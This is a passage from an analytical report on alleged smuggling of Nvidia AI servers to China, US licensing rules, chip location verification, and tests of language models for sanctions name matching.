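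The two checks that could have applied both relied on information from the suspects. Sellers asked who the end user was and allegedly received false answers. Forwarders and customs officers mostly sort exports by the description on the form, and a description of generic parts does not prompt a licence check. Opening a box would have revealed a GPU under an unfamiliar brand. A forwarder could also have looked up the brand and found no manufacturer, but the same search would flag many legitimate shipments of unbranded components.

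Benlin Yuan, the head of a Virginia IT company, faces a charge of conspiring to violate export controls. He allegedly helped organise people to inspect the relabelled goods for a Hong Kong logistics company, and agreed to tell them not to mention China. After federal authorities detained some equipment, he allegedly discussed a story his company could use to get it back. The Justice Department did not disclose how the authorities had found the equipment. It seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash overall.

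### A reseller whose orders looked normal

Greg Lui's company, EarthMade Computer in City of Industry, California, sells servers, so it was a more plausible customer for them than a property firm. Agents arrested Lui on 1 October 2026 on an indictment accusing him of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

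The owner of a solution provider and others allegedly gave US manufacturers false documents naming permissible end users in countries for which the servers needed no licence. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes an alleged route through Malaysia and Singapore. One order in January 2024 was for 27 servers at about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. The servers travelled from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur with a packing list indicating that their GPUs could not go to China without a licence (IANS, *US man charged in $300 million China tech case*, 2026), but such a notice only helps handlers who intend to comply.

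The manufacturers' check was to request documents, and the sales passed because the documents were allegedly false and the stated destination was allowed. The payments were a better clue, since two Malaysian shipping companies allegedly paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. Shipping companies usually earn money by moving other people's goods, so payments of that size for servers should have prompted a bank to ask who the real buyer was.

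In March 2024 an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian government official by email that the 27 servers had gone on to a buyer in China. Neither Kovar nor IANS reports whether that email started the American investigation, which led to an arrest two and a half years later. The IANS story about Lui also quotes an assistant attorney general on "dummy servers", but his words match an earlier announcement about Supermicro almost exactly, so they are weak evidence that anyone staged an inspection for EarthMade.

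It may soon be harder to declare Malaysia as the destination in export paperwork. The Commerce Department announced on 16 November that advanced-chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

### An order that two companies stopped

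In October 2023 Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, saying that he was acting for a company in Thailand. 600 of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges that he, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly always intended the servers for China. English signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order.

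The server maker was about to review the order for compliance when English asked it to add Zheng and Kelly to the email thread. Someone at the company noticed that Zheng's firm was in China and thought it "odd" that nobody from the Thai customer was copied. The chip maker then tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale never went through. In April 2024 English allegedly tried again with a second Thai company and another signed certificate, this time for 500 servers, but that order also failed.

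Two checks worked here, though no list would have produced an alert. A person read the names on an email, and a second company tried to confirm that the customer would really use the servers.

The Daily Signal reports that, according to the complaint, Nvidia and Supermicro tipped off law enforcement. An Nvidia spokesperson told the outlet that the case showed the company's diligence working. That seems fair for this order, but a company seldom learns about the attempts that succeed. Investigators also obtained text messages in which Zheng allegedly told Kelly not to mention China when recruiting partners. The arrests came in March 2026, about two years after the sellers refused the order.

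### Alleged help from inside the manufacturer

Supermicro, formally Super Micro Computer, is a large American maker of AI servers. Six days before announcing the Thai case, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment against one of Supermicro's co-founders, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, and two others. Supermicro's checks had helped to stop the Thai order, so the two cases allow a rough comparison between outsiders and insiders using a false customer.

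The buyer was a Southeast Asian company that prosecutors have not named. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* puts its purchases in 2024 and 2025 at about $2.5 billion. Liaw, then a board member and senior vice-president, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in Taiwan, allegedly directed the buyer's executives to place the orders. False records named the buyer as the end user. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to the buyer through its own facilities in Taiwan. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

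About $510 million of servers went that way between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, according to the indictment. This was roughly seven times the buyer's average pace of about $72 million every three weeks, based on the $2.5 billion over two years. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) reports that the buyer accounted for 5% of Supermicro's revenue from 2024 to 2025.

As purchases rose, Supermicro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The indictment accuses Liaw and Chang of getting the holds removed. Chang allegedly managed access during the audits, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it seem that the buyer had enough data-centre space for everything it had ordered.

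There was therefore an alert, and the failure came after it, as with the manual overrides at Applied Materials. A firm can reduce the risk by barring anyone who gains from a sale from releasing a hold on it, choosing the auditor or arranging the visit. A monthly report on overrides would also help if it named the person who asked for each release.

Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas at the buyer's storage sites, including for an audit by Supermicro in August 2025, when the real machines were already in China. The auditors counted 2,107 servers, EconoTimes reports. If the buyer had only those servers, its $2.5 billion in purchases would work out at nearly $1.2 million each, about four times the price in EarthMade's order. Newer servers cost more, but the count probably covered only part of the purchases. An audit misses the rest if it doesn't compare its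 count with the sales ledger. Switching on a sample of the machines would have shown that they did not work.

In December 2025 the Commerce Department carried out its own inspection. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a Taiwanese broker, had allegedly worked with another broker to prepare replicas for the visit by moving labels and serial-number stickers onto them, and surveillance cameras recorded the work. The Justice Department did not say in its announcement whether the replicas fooled the inspectors or what had prompted the inspection. The indictment followed three months later, and the evidence it describes includes the footage and the defendants' encrypted messages.

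Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to the court docket cited in Freifeld's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His four counts include a conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The March indictment contained only the other three, which concern export controls, smuggling and defrauding the United States. EconoTimes describes a plea agreement dated 12 November that requires Sun to testify if prosecutors ask. That date is hard to reconcile with an October plea, but it may belong to a later document.

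Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and Chang remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, as the company notes in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). Its chief executive says the individuals deceived the company too.

### Adding up the cases

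Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, and Dennis both give a combined figure of $974 million. This is the rounded sum of $3.89 million, $160 million, $510 million and $300 million, but those amounts measure different things, and the total omits two of the six cases.

| Case | Dollar figure | What it counts | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | Tens of millions | Chips allegedly exported | Complaint, August 2025 |
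| Janford Realtor | $3.89 million | Wire transfers allegedly received from China | Indictment of four people, November 2025 |
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million | Chips exported, plus attempts | Hsu and Hao Global: guilty pleas, October 2025. Gong and Yuan: charges, December 2025 |
| Thai orders | $170 million | First order, never completed | Complaints against three people, March 2026 |
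| Supermicro | $510 million | Servers allegedly diverted in about three weeks | Sun: guilty plea, October 2026. Liaw: not guilty plea. Chang: at large |
| EarthMade | More than $300 million | Servers allegedly smuggled | Indictment and arrest of Lui, October 2026 |

The Janford figure is money received, so it is a poor measure of the goods' value. The Gatekeeper figure includes chips that may never have left the country. In the Supermicro case, the $510 million is a minimum because it covers only a few weeks of the relationship, while the $2.5 billion is the value of everything the buyer bought, whether or not it reached China. The Supermicro and EarthMade figures alone total at least $810 million of servers that prosecutors say went to China. Neither figure has been tested at trial.

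Some of these stages may be out of date. Hsu was due to be sentenced in February 2026. EconoTimes mentions judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence among the five cases it covers, but it doesn't say which defendants they concern. It lists Sun's sentencing for 8 September 2027 and Liaw's next court date as 3 May 2027. Each case's docket should show its current stage.

### Which failures better matching could catch

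Apart from what Hsu, Hao Global and Sun have admitted, the table sorts allegations. Most cases appear in more than one row.

| Failure | Where it appears | Could better name or ownership matching catch it? | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer not on any list | All six cases | No, because the list has no entry to match | Checks on the buyer's age, business and payers |
| False end user | All except perhaps ALX, where forwarders stood in for the recipient | Only if the true customer is listed and its name appears in the file | Independent confirmation, which stopped the first Thai order |
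| Insider help | Supermicro; the alleged supplier in the Janford case | No | Holds that sales staff can't release, and auditors they don't choose |
| Altered goods | Gatekeeper, Supermicro | No | Opening boxes, and checking the brand and product |
| Staged inspection | Supermicro | No | Switching machines on, and comparing counts with sales |

Lowering a match threshold would not have changed any of these outcomes, and tracing ownership would have added little in most cases. Janford, for example, was owned by two people in the United States, and prosecutors don't mention either being on a list. The exception is Yuan's company in Virginia, the American subsidiary of a large Beijing IT group. A seller that looked up its parent would have had a reason to ask where any GPUs were going, though Chinese ownership alone doesn't show that a company is diverting goods.

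Name matching is more useful against a firm's own records, as the Cadence case showed. English allegedly signed for both Thai companies, so searching for the contacts on refused orders could have linked the April 2024 request to the one that had collapsed two months earlier. The search should also compare email addresses and phone numbers, because a name as common as Matthew Kelly would match innocent buyers. When prosecutors announce a case, a seller can search its records for the companies and people named, and treat a match as a reason to review past orders, not as proof that an unconvicted defendant is guilty.

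## Checking where AI chips really go

In most of the chip cases, the seller relied on the buyer's account of where the machines were going. As of December 2026, sellers have to find out more, because some licence requirements depend on who owns the buyer or who will rent the machines after they arrive. There are also several methods for checking on a chip after delivery.

### Which sales need a licence

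US rules identify advanced AI chips by classification number. The main numbers are 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them, along with related codes ending in ".z", according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Nvidia's H100, H200 and Blackwell chips fall under these rules.

| Sale | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| To China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo | Yes |
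| To any country, for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places | Yes, since November 2023 |
| To Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Yes, since 19 November 2026, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is based in the US and the exporter files reports |
| To a data centre anywhere that supplies companies from embargoed countries or Macau with a large amount of computing power | Yes, since 19 November 2026 |

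For a year, exporters could doubt whether they still needed licences to sell AI chips to companies with Chinese parents. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the Biden administration. That scheme had absorbed some older requirements. Reuters then reported that Chinese AI companies might have obtained Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia, according to Quartz (2026). On 31 May 2026 BIS told exporters that the licence requirement predated the Diffusion Rule and that they should keep applying for licences.

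BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, formally repealed the Diffusion Rule and added the requirements for the five countries and for data centres. A seller needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that a data centre will supply significant computing power to companies based in China or the other embargoed places. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which comes to roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers.

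Linked data centres count as a single data centre. The rule also covers a change of use, so an operator that starts supplying Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence even if it took no part in the original export. Data centres that were already doing this have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January, so the details may change.

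China can still get some of these chips lawfully. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing licence applications for H200-class chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to Pillsbury, another law firm, the conditions are that an independent US laboratory tests the chips and that shipments to China and Macau don't exceed half the volume shipped to US customers. The buyer must also explain how it will keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

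Sellers can't avoid "knowledge" by not asking questions. BIS published guidance in May 2025 on the warning signs of chip diversion. One is a data centre that can't show it has the power, cooling and space to run the machines it has ordered. Another is a customer that bought no advanced chips before the October 2022 controls.

### One order, from the office to the rack

Suppose Selvane Compute, a fictional cloud company in Johor, Malaysia, orders 100 servers with eight H100s each. The seller needs a licence because Selvane is in Malaysia and has no American parent. The 800 chips total about 12.7 million units, so Selvane would cross the data-centre threshold if it rented all of them to Chinese companies.

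| Check | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | The company exists and has run servers before | A real company can act for someone else |
| Owner | Where the ultimate parent is based | The person on the register may hold shares for another |
| Data-centre lease | Someone has agreed to provide the space | The lease may be false, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case |
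| Power and space | The site could run these machines | The capacity may be committed to other customers |
| Delivery records | The goods reached an address | Papers can be forged, and goods can move on |
| Serial numbers | Labels match the order | Someone may have moved the labels |
| Later inspection | Working machines were there that day | The machines may leave the next day |

The seller traces Selvane's owners as it would for sanctions, but it needs to know where the ultimate parent is based, even if that parent isn't on a list. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest that exporters use specialised platforms to search corporate filings for these links. They rate such checks as moderately effective and note that the checks work only before the sale. Finding out who will rent the machines is harder. No public register lists a cloud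 company's customers, so the seller has to rely largely on Selvane's own records.

Power is easier to check. An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so the order needs about one megawatt before cooling. The seller can ask the landlord and the electricity company to confirm that Selvane has that much power, using contact details it found independently. However, each seller sees only its own order, while BIS can add up the licence applications for one address and compare the total with the site's capacity.

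Avellar and Grunewald propose checking deliveries by tracing a random sample of chips through the licence, the carrier's tracking data, the waybill and the warehouse's receiving log. Several companies produce these records, so a forger would have to make them all match. The researchers still rate the method's effectiveness as low. It works mainly for direct sales, and many customers buy through distributors and small resellers. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does unless they had "knowledge" that it would divert the chips. Foreign resellers are liable under US law too, but investigators may need another government's help to see the resellers' files.

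An inspector who visits Selvane doesn't have to check all 800 chips. If 5 percent were missing, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of including at least one missing chip. That holds only if the inspector chooses the sample and tests the machines as well as reading the labels, since the Supermicro indictment describes replicas with real serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald also recommend checking the identities of the staff who guide inspectors against names supplied beforehand.

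On-site inspections get high ratings, but BIS has too few people to make them routine. Video inspections cost less but are easier to fake, including with AI-generated footage. A newer idea is the random return request, in which the seller or an auditor names a chip and asks the customer to send it back at short notice. A customer that has shipped the chip to China can't easily comply. The ratings for all these methods are judgements, and nobody has yet measured how many diverted chips each would find.

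### Locating a chip by how fast it answers

Inspections show where a chip was on one day. Location verification can repeat the check continually by timing the chip's replies to messages.

A landmark, which is a server in a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Because the number is new each time, an old reply can't be reused, and the signature shows which chip answered. A replica with a copied label can't sign because it doesn't have the key.

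The landmark measures t, the time in milliseconds between sending the number and receiving the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond and have to go there and back, so

distance ≤ 200 × t / 2 km

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 km. It may be much closer, since cables rarely run straight, and routers and the chip itself take time to respond. These delays can only make a chip seem farther away, so the method gives a maximum distance. Radio signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, so if part of the route might be wireless, the safe limit for the same reply is 1,500 km.

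Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from one of Selvane's chips in 3 milliseconds. The chip is then within 300 km of the landmark, or 450 km on the cautious figure. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km away, so one nearby landmark is enough to show that the chip is not in mainland China or on Hainan. It doesn't show that the chip is in Johor, because that range also covers Singapore and part of Indonesia.

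With several landmarks, a verifier can draw a circle around each and look for the chip where the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes software that estimates the most likely position from several distances. These estimates are weaker evidence than the limits set by the circles because they assume normal network delays, and a slow connection can shift them. The paper concludes that network timing alone is not sufficient, and notes that users near the borders of restricted countries need greater accuracy. Hanoi, for example, is about 140 km from China. To rule out China, a landmark in Hanoi would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds by fibre, or 0.9 if radio is possible, and ordinary internet routes often take longer.

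The method also reveals little about chips that don't respond, including those in a crate or a warehouse. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 of 100,000 chips are silent because of repairs or network faults, and that smugglers have taken another 100. Only one in eleven of the silent chips has been smuggled. Repaired chips come back online, so smuggled chips make up a growing share of those that stay silent, and an investigator should start with the chips that have been silent longest. Small diversions would remain hard to spot. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, about seven servers' worth, between July 2025 and January 2026.

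### Nvidia's own checks

*NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2 October 2026) reports that US officials pointed to gaps in Nvidia's due diligence over smuggling. Nvidia had earlier cited the failed Thai order as evidence that its checks worked. Both can be true, because someone tried to confirm the end user of the Thai order. On 30 November Nvidia announced stronger oversight of how customers buy, deploy and access its products. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

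Nvidia's new compliance chief will report to both Huang and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Direct access to the board should help if a senior executive wants a suspicious shipment released, as prosecutors allege happened at Supermicro.

According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Nvidia will also require "neoclouds" outside the US, newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips, to run its free Fleet Intelligence software. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses operating data and communication delays to assess whether they are at authorised sites, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026).

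This should help most with a customer that installs its machines and later moves some of them. A smuggler who never plugs the machines in at the declared site won't install the software, so Nvidia also has to compare the chips that report in with the chips it sold. Most of the alleged buyers in the criminal cases were resellers or shell companies, which a requirement for cloud companies might not have covered.

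### Chinese-owned buyers in California

On 25 November, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reported that at least two of Nvidia's California customers have Chinese owners. *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (Deutscher, 2026) attributes the analysis to C4ADS.

RiCloud AI, a data-centre firm in San Jose, belongs to Yuxing InfoTech, a Shenzhen company listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. RiCloud became an Nvidia partner about ten weeks after it was incorporated, according to Faisal (2026), in *CBS Investigation*. This year it agreed to lease 300 servers for $120 million to a Taiwanese company previously known for importing whisky. The price is almost 200 times the customer's profit last year, which was $609,000. A company can raise money and change its business, but a seller comparing the order with the customer's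 past work would have reason to ask who would use the servers. US authorities have not accused RiCloud or its parent of any violation, according to *CBS* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

The other company, Aivres, makes servers. It used to be called Inspur, the name of a Chinese technology group that BIS put on the Entity List in 2023, but Aivres itself is not on the list. Asia Times, citing the New York Times, reports that Aivres's technology exports to Southeast Asia from April 2024 to February 2026 were worth at least $5.6 billion, including over $3 billion in computers with Blackwell chips. The New York Times found that Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, ultimately used the servers.

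List checks can't flag either company as a buyer because neither is listed. A sale between two companies in California also isn't an export, so the licence rule for companies with Chinese parents doesn't apply at that point. The rule could apply later if RiCloud sent servers abroad for its own use.

The Affiliates Rule would probably not have closed the gap even if it had stayed in force. None of these accounts describes Yuxing as listed. Deutscher calls Aivres a subsidiary of Inspur, while PC Gamer, citing the Wall Street Journal, says Inspur owns one-third of Aivres's parent. If the one-third figure is right and there are no other listed owners, Aivres falls well below the rule's 50 percent threshold.

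A seller could have found RiCloud's parent in one step from stock exchange filings. That discovery would have justified asking where the servers would run and who would rent them, though it would not have made the sale illegal.

CBS also found that some of the Chinese-owned companies later leased or sold chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). An earlier example shows why leasing is hard to police by location. Aivres sold 32 racks of Blackwell chips, about 2,300 chips in all, to an Indonesian company, and INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used them remotely from China. A location check would have found the chips in Jakarta, where they were supposed to be. Lawyers considered the arrangement legal at the time, according to Tom's Hardware.

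The November rule changes that. Even if each of those chips were no faster than an H100, together they would exceed the data-centre threshold three times over. To comply, a data centre has to know where each customer's ultimate parent is based and how much computing power the customer uses. Avellar and Grunewald propose independent audits of customers' computing use and rate these audits as moderately effective.

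Malaysia has advised data-centre operators not to host or serve seven US-blacklisted companies, including the Singapore-based cloud firm Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). The advice doesn't help with Chinese-owned tenants that aren't blacklisted, which operators are now also expected to look for under American law.

The rule has already affected the market. Deutscher cites a CNBC report that companies have put an unusually high number of Nvidia GPUs up for sale, including thousands of B300s, apparently because they had meant the chips for data centres with Chinese customers. Second-hand buyers may have no contact with Nvidia, so the reseller's checks matter as much as the original seller's.

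### The Chip Security Act and the objections to tracking

The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check on exported AI chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to impose the requirement, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Companies could comply through location signals, inspections or their own statements, depending on what the department chooses, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

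Some of these options are much weaker than others. A company's statement adds little to the end-user certificates that prosecutors say were false in the Thai case. Rehman also points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which could be announced in advance, giving customers time to prepare.

The bill is close to passing. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that another bill in the package would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

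The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, told Congress in March that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, though they put nothing in writing. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for chips whose operators co-operate, but it doesn't show that the method would work against a determined smuggler.

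**Privacy.** A signed reply reveals a chip's identity and rough location, which the seller should know anyway. Operating data is more sensitive because it could show how heavily a customer uses its machines and when. A seller that needs only the location can collect just the timing replies and delete them after a set period.

**Security** is a stronger objection. A secret key and the software that uses it give attackers new targets, and foreign customers may suspect that Washington can secretly control their machines. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market, which Nvidia denied. The danger depends on what the mechanism can do. If it can only report the chip's location, a flaw might expose or falsify that information. Some researchers have also proposed chips that restrict their own operation in banned places, and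 a flaw in one of those could shut down an honest customer's data centre.

The cost to the government looks small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates it at about $12 million over 2026 to 2031, roughly the price of 43 of the servers in the EarthMade order. Companies would also face costs, which depend heavily on the method. Timing messages cost little once the software is running, but sending auditors to data centres around the world is expensive.

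Some in the industry fear **lost sales** if foreign customers avoid chips that report their location. Other companies have written in support of the bill, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, and supporters argue that tracking would let firms sell to countries like Malaysia and Indonesia without fear that the chips will end up in China. That argument became stronger in November. Both countries now face a licence requirement, and the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping its servers to four countries in the region, Deutscher notes. A Malaysian buyer would rather have a chip that reports its location than no chip, but this helps only if BIS treats the location reports as a reason to grant the licence, and the November rule as published does not commit BIS to doing so.

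## Using language models to match records and clear alerts

Inspections and location signals deal with goods that have already left, but most screening happens earlier, when reviewers clear thousands of false alarms for every listed party they find. Language models could take over part of that work, and researchers have tested them on three tasks.

A language model can compare two records and estimate whether they describe the same party. It can judge an alert under a bank's written policy and either close it or pass it to an investigator. It can also gather and summarize evidence, such as news reports, for a person who makes the decision. An investigator can check a bad summary against its sources, but probably nobody will look again at an alert that a model wrongly closed.

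### Comparing names and addresses

Allen and Hatfield tested how well language models compare records, using 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists. They paired each one with an exact copy, an unrelated entry, a variant that should match and a lookalike that should not, which made 2,756 pairs. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, drafted the variants and lookalikes, and the researchers reviewed them. Eight other models, a larger and a smaller one each from Anthropic, Meta, Mistral AI and Amazon, then scored every pair from 0 to 100.

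The best fuzzy method in the test was the "weighted ratio", which chooses among several string comparisons based on the lengths of the names. Averaged over thresholds from 80 to 95, the larger models raised 92% fewer false alarms than this method and found 11% more true matches. The smaller models raised 80% fewer false alarms and also found 11% more true matches.

Fuzzy matching methods gave lookalikes about the same scores as true variants, so no threshold could separate them well. The language models mostly gave scores below 10 or above 90, and moving the threshold from 80 to 95 barely changed their results.

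The detection gain depends heavily on how a bank already cleans and matches text. On raw text, the models found 40% more true matches than the average fuzzy method. After the researchers cleaned the text, the gap fell to about 17%, and using the weighted ratio narrowed it to 11%. A bank with poor cleaning rules can therefore get most of the extra detections by improving those rules and using the weighted ratio, without a language model. Cleaning barely narrowed the gap in false alarms.

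The test's published examples treat the listed name NPC International and the name NVC International as different organisations, and do the same with Mellat Insurance Company and Mellot Insurance Corp. The variants that should match are mostly abbreviations, such as "N.P.C. Int'l". A model can therefore score well partly by treating a changed letter as a sign of a different company. If a clerk types Aldorin as Aldoryn, such a model lets a listed company through. The names alone can't show whether NVC is another firm or a typo, though an address or company number might. Some of the 92% reduction probably comes from removing alerts that a careful bank would want to see.

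All ten countries in the data write in Latin letters, and Allen and Hatfield left out personal names because the lists contain so many transliterations of them. The most common original languages on OFAC's lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi, so the test leaves out much of the hardest matching. It also compares prepared pairs rather than screening customers against a whole list.

### Sending only the doubtful pairs to the model

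The larger models took 0.45 seconds per pair, about 25,000 times as long as the fuzzy methods. Allen and Hatfield therefore built a cascade, in which cheap methods decide the easy cases:

1. If the two strings are identical, the score is 100.
2. Otherwise the software computes the weighted ratio. Below 45 it returns 0, and above 98 it returns 100.
3. Anything in between goes to the language model.

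The model takes roughly 0.45 seconds per pair and the fuzzy step takes almost no time. The measured average was 0.248 seconds per pair, so about 55% of the pairs reached the model. Accuracy stayed almost the same. With the fastest large model as the last step, the average fell to 0.124 seconds.

The share of pairs sent to the model would be very different at a bank, because half the test pairs were variants and lookalikes, which the cascade is supposed to pass on, whereas nearly all of a bank's pairs are unrelated. But unrelated pairs can easily score above 45. Any two firms whose names end in "Shipping Company Limited" do so on those three words alone, so a bank still needs a candidate search before the cascade. If that search left two million pairs a day and 5% of them scored between the bounds, the model would receive 100,000 calls a day. At 200 requests a minute, the lowest service limit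 in the study, they would take more than eight hours.

Allen and Hatfield chose the bounds using the same pairs on which they measured accuracy, so another set of names would need its own bounds. The lower bound needs the most care because pairs that fall below it never reach the model, including those in which someone has altered a name on purpose.

A bank could instead give the model only the alerts its existing software raises. The 50,000 false alarms in the earlier example would take one model a little over six hours, compared with 8,300 hours of human review. But the model could then only remove alerts. To find listed parties the software misses, it would also have to check the far more numerous pairs that score below the alert threshold.

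### What an F1 score hides

Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSanctions Pairs*, used much more varied data. OpenSanctions merges lists from many governments, and its analysts decide whether records from different lists describe the same party. The researchers published 755,540 of these labelled pairs, drawn from 293 sources in 45 jurisdictions, and reported results mainly as F1, a single number that combines precision and recall:

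F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. A program that always answers "match" on these pairs has a recall of 100% and a precision of 76.9%, the share of pairs that really match. Its F1 is 2 × 0.769 × 1 / 1.769, or about 87%. OpenSanctions' rule-based matcher achieved an F1 of 91.3%, which is less impressive than it sounds because it is only about 4 points higher.

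Even the 0.870 is somewhat inflated. When analysts merge two records of a politician, the software also merges the records that link him to his office. These automatic merges are all matches and make up a third of the data. About 65% of the pairs that analysts judged themselves are matches, so answering "match" every time on those pairs would give an F1 of about 0.79.

| Method, without worked examples in the prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 | Misses per 1,000 true matches |
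|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "match" | 76.9% | 100% | 87.0% | 0 |
| Rule-based matcher | 84.5% | 99.4% | 91.3% | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 96.2% | 99.3% | 97.8% | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 99.1% | 99.0% | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.4% | 98.7% | 98.5% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.1% | 92.1% | 95.5% | 80 |

The rules missed fewer true matches than every leading model. Only Claude 3 Haiku, an old and small model, had higher recall (99.44% against 99.42%), and its precision was nearly as poor as that of the rules. The rules have high recall because their threshold is very low, 0.15 on a scale that ends at 1. OpenSanctions prefers to catch every possible match and pay analysts to sort them. As a result, the rules accepted about 62% of the pairs that don't match, while GPT-4o accepted about 4%.

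Whether a bank should replace the rules with GPT-4o depends on how common true matches are among its alerts. In the benchmark's proportions, the switch avoids about 55 false alarms for each additional miss. At ten minutes a review, that saves about nine hours, and few compliance managers would accept a missed listed party in exchange. But true matches are much rarer among a bank's alerts. With 10 listed parties among 50,000 other alerts, GPT-4o would avoid about 29,000 reviews and miss an additional 0.03 listed parties on average, which is more than 900,000 reviews avoided for each additional miss. The benchmark's F1 scores don't show this difference because they depend on how common true matches are in the test.

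The second calculation holds only if the error rates carry over to a bank, and there is good reason to doubt that. The recall figures leave out matches the candidate search missed, because pairs of records with no searchable feature in common never entered the data. Only 3.8% of the pairs compare Latin letters with another script, which is one of the two areas where the models' errors cluster. Smith and colleagues also did not study evasion. The benchmark didn't include a newer rule-based matcher that OpenSanctions had released, described in *Rosetta, not Roulette* (2025), which aims to raise fewer false alarms. The gap between models and current rules may therefore be smaller than the measured gap.

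The models' other weakness was handling small data errors. Prompted to look for contradictions, they sometimes treated a birth date one day out as proof that two records described different people. The rules made the opposite error and matched different people. They gave a score of 0.98 to two men called Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons, who have different fathers and different national identity numbers.

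### Newer models and longer prompts

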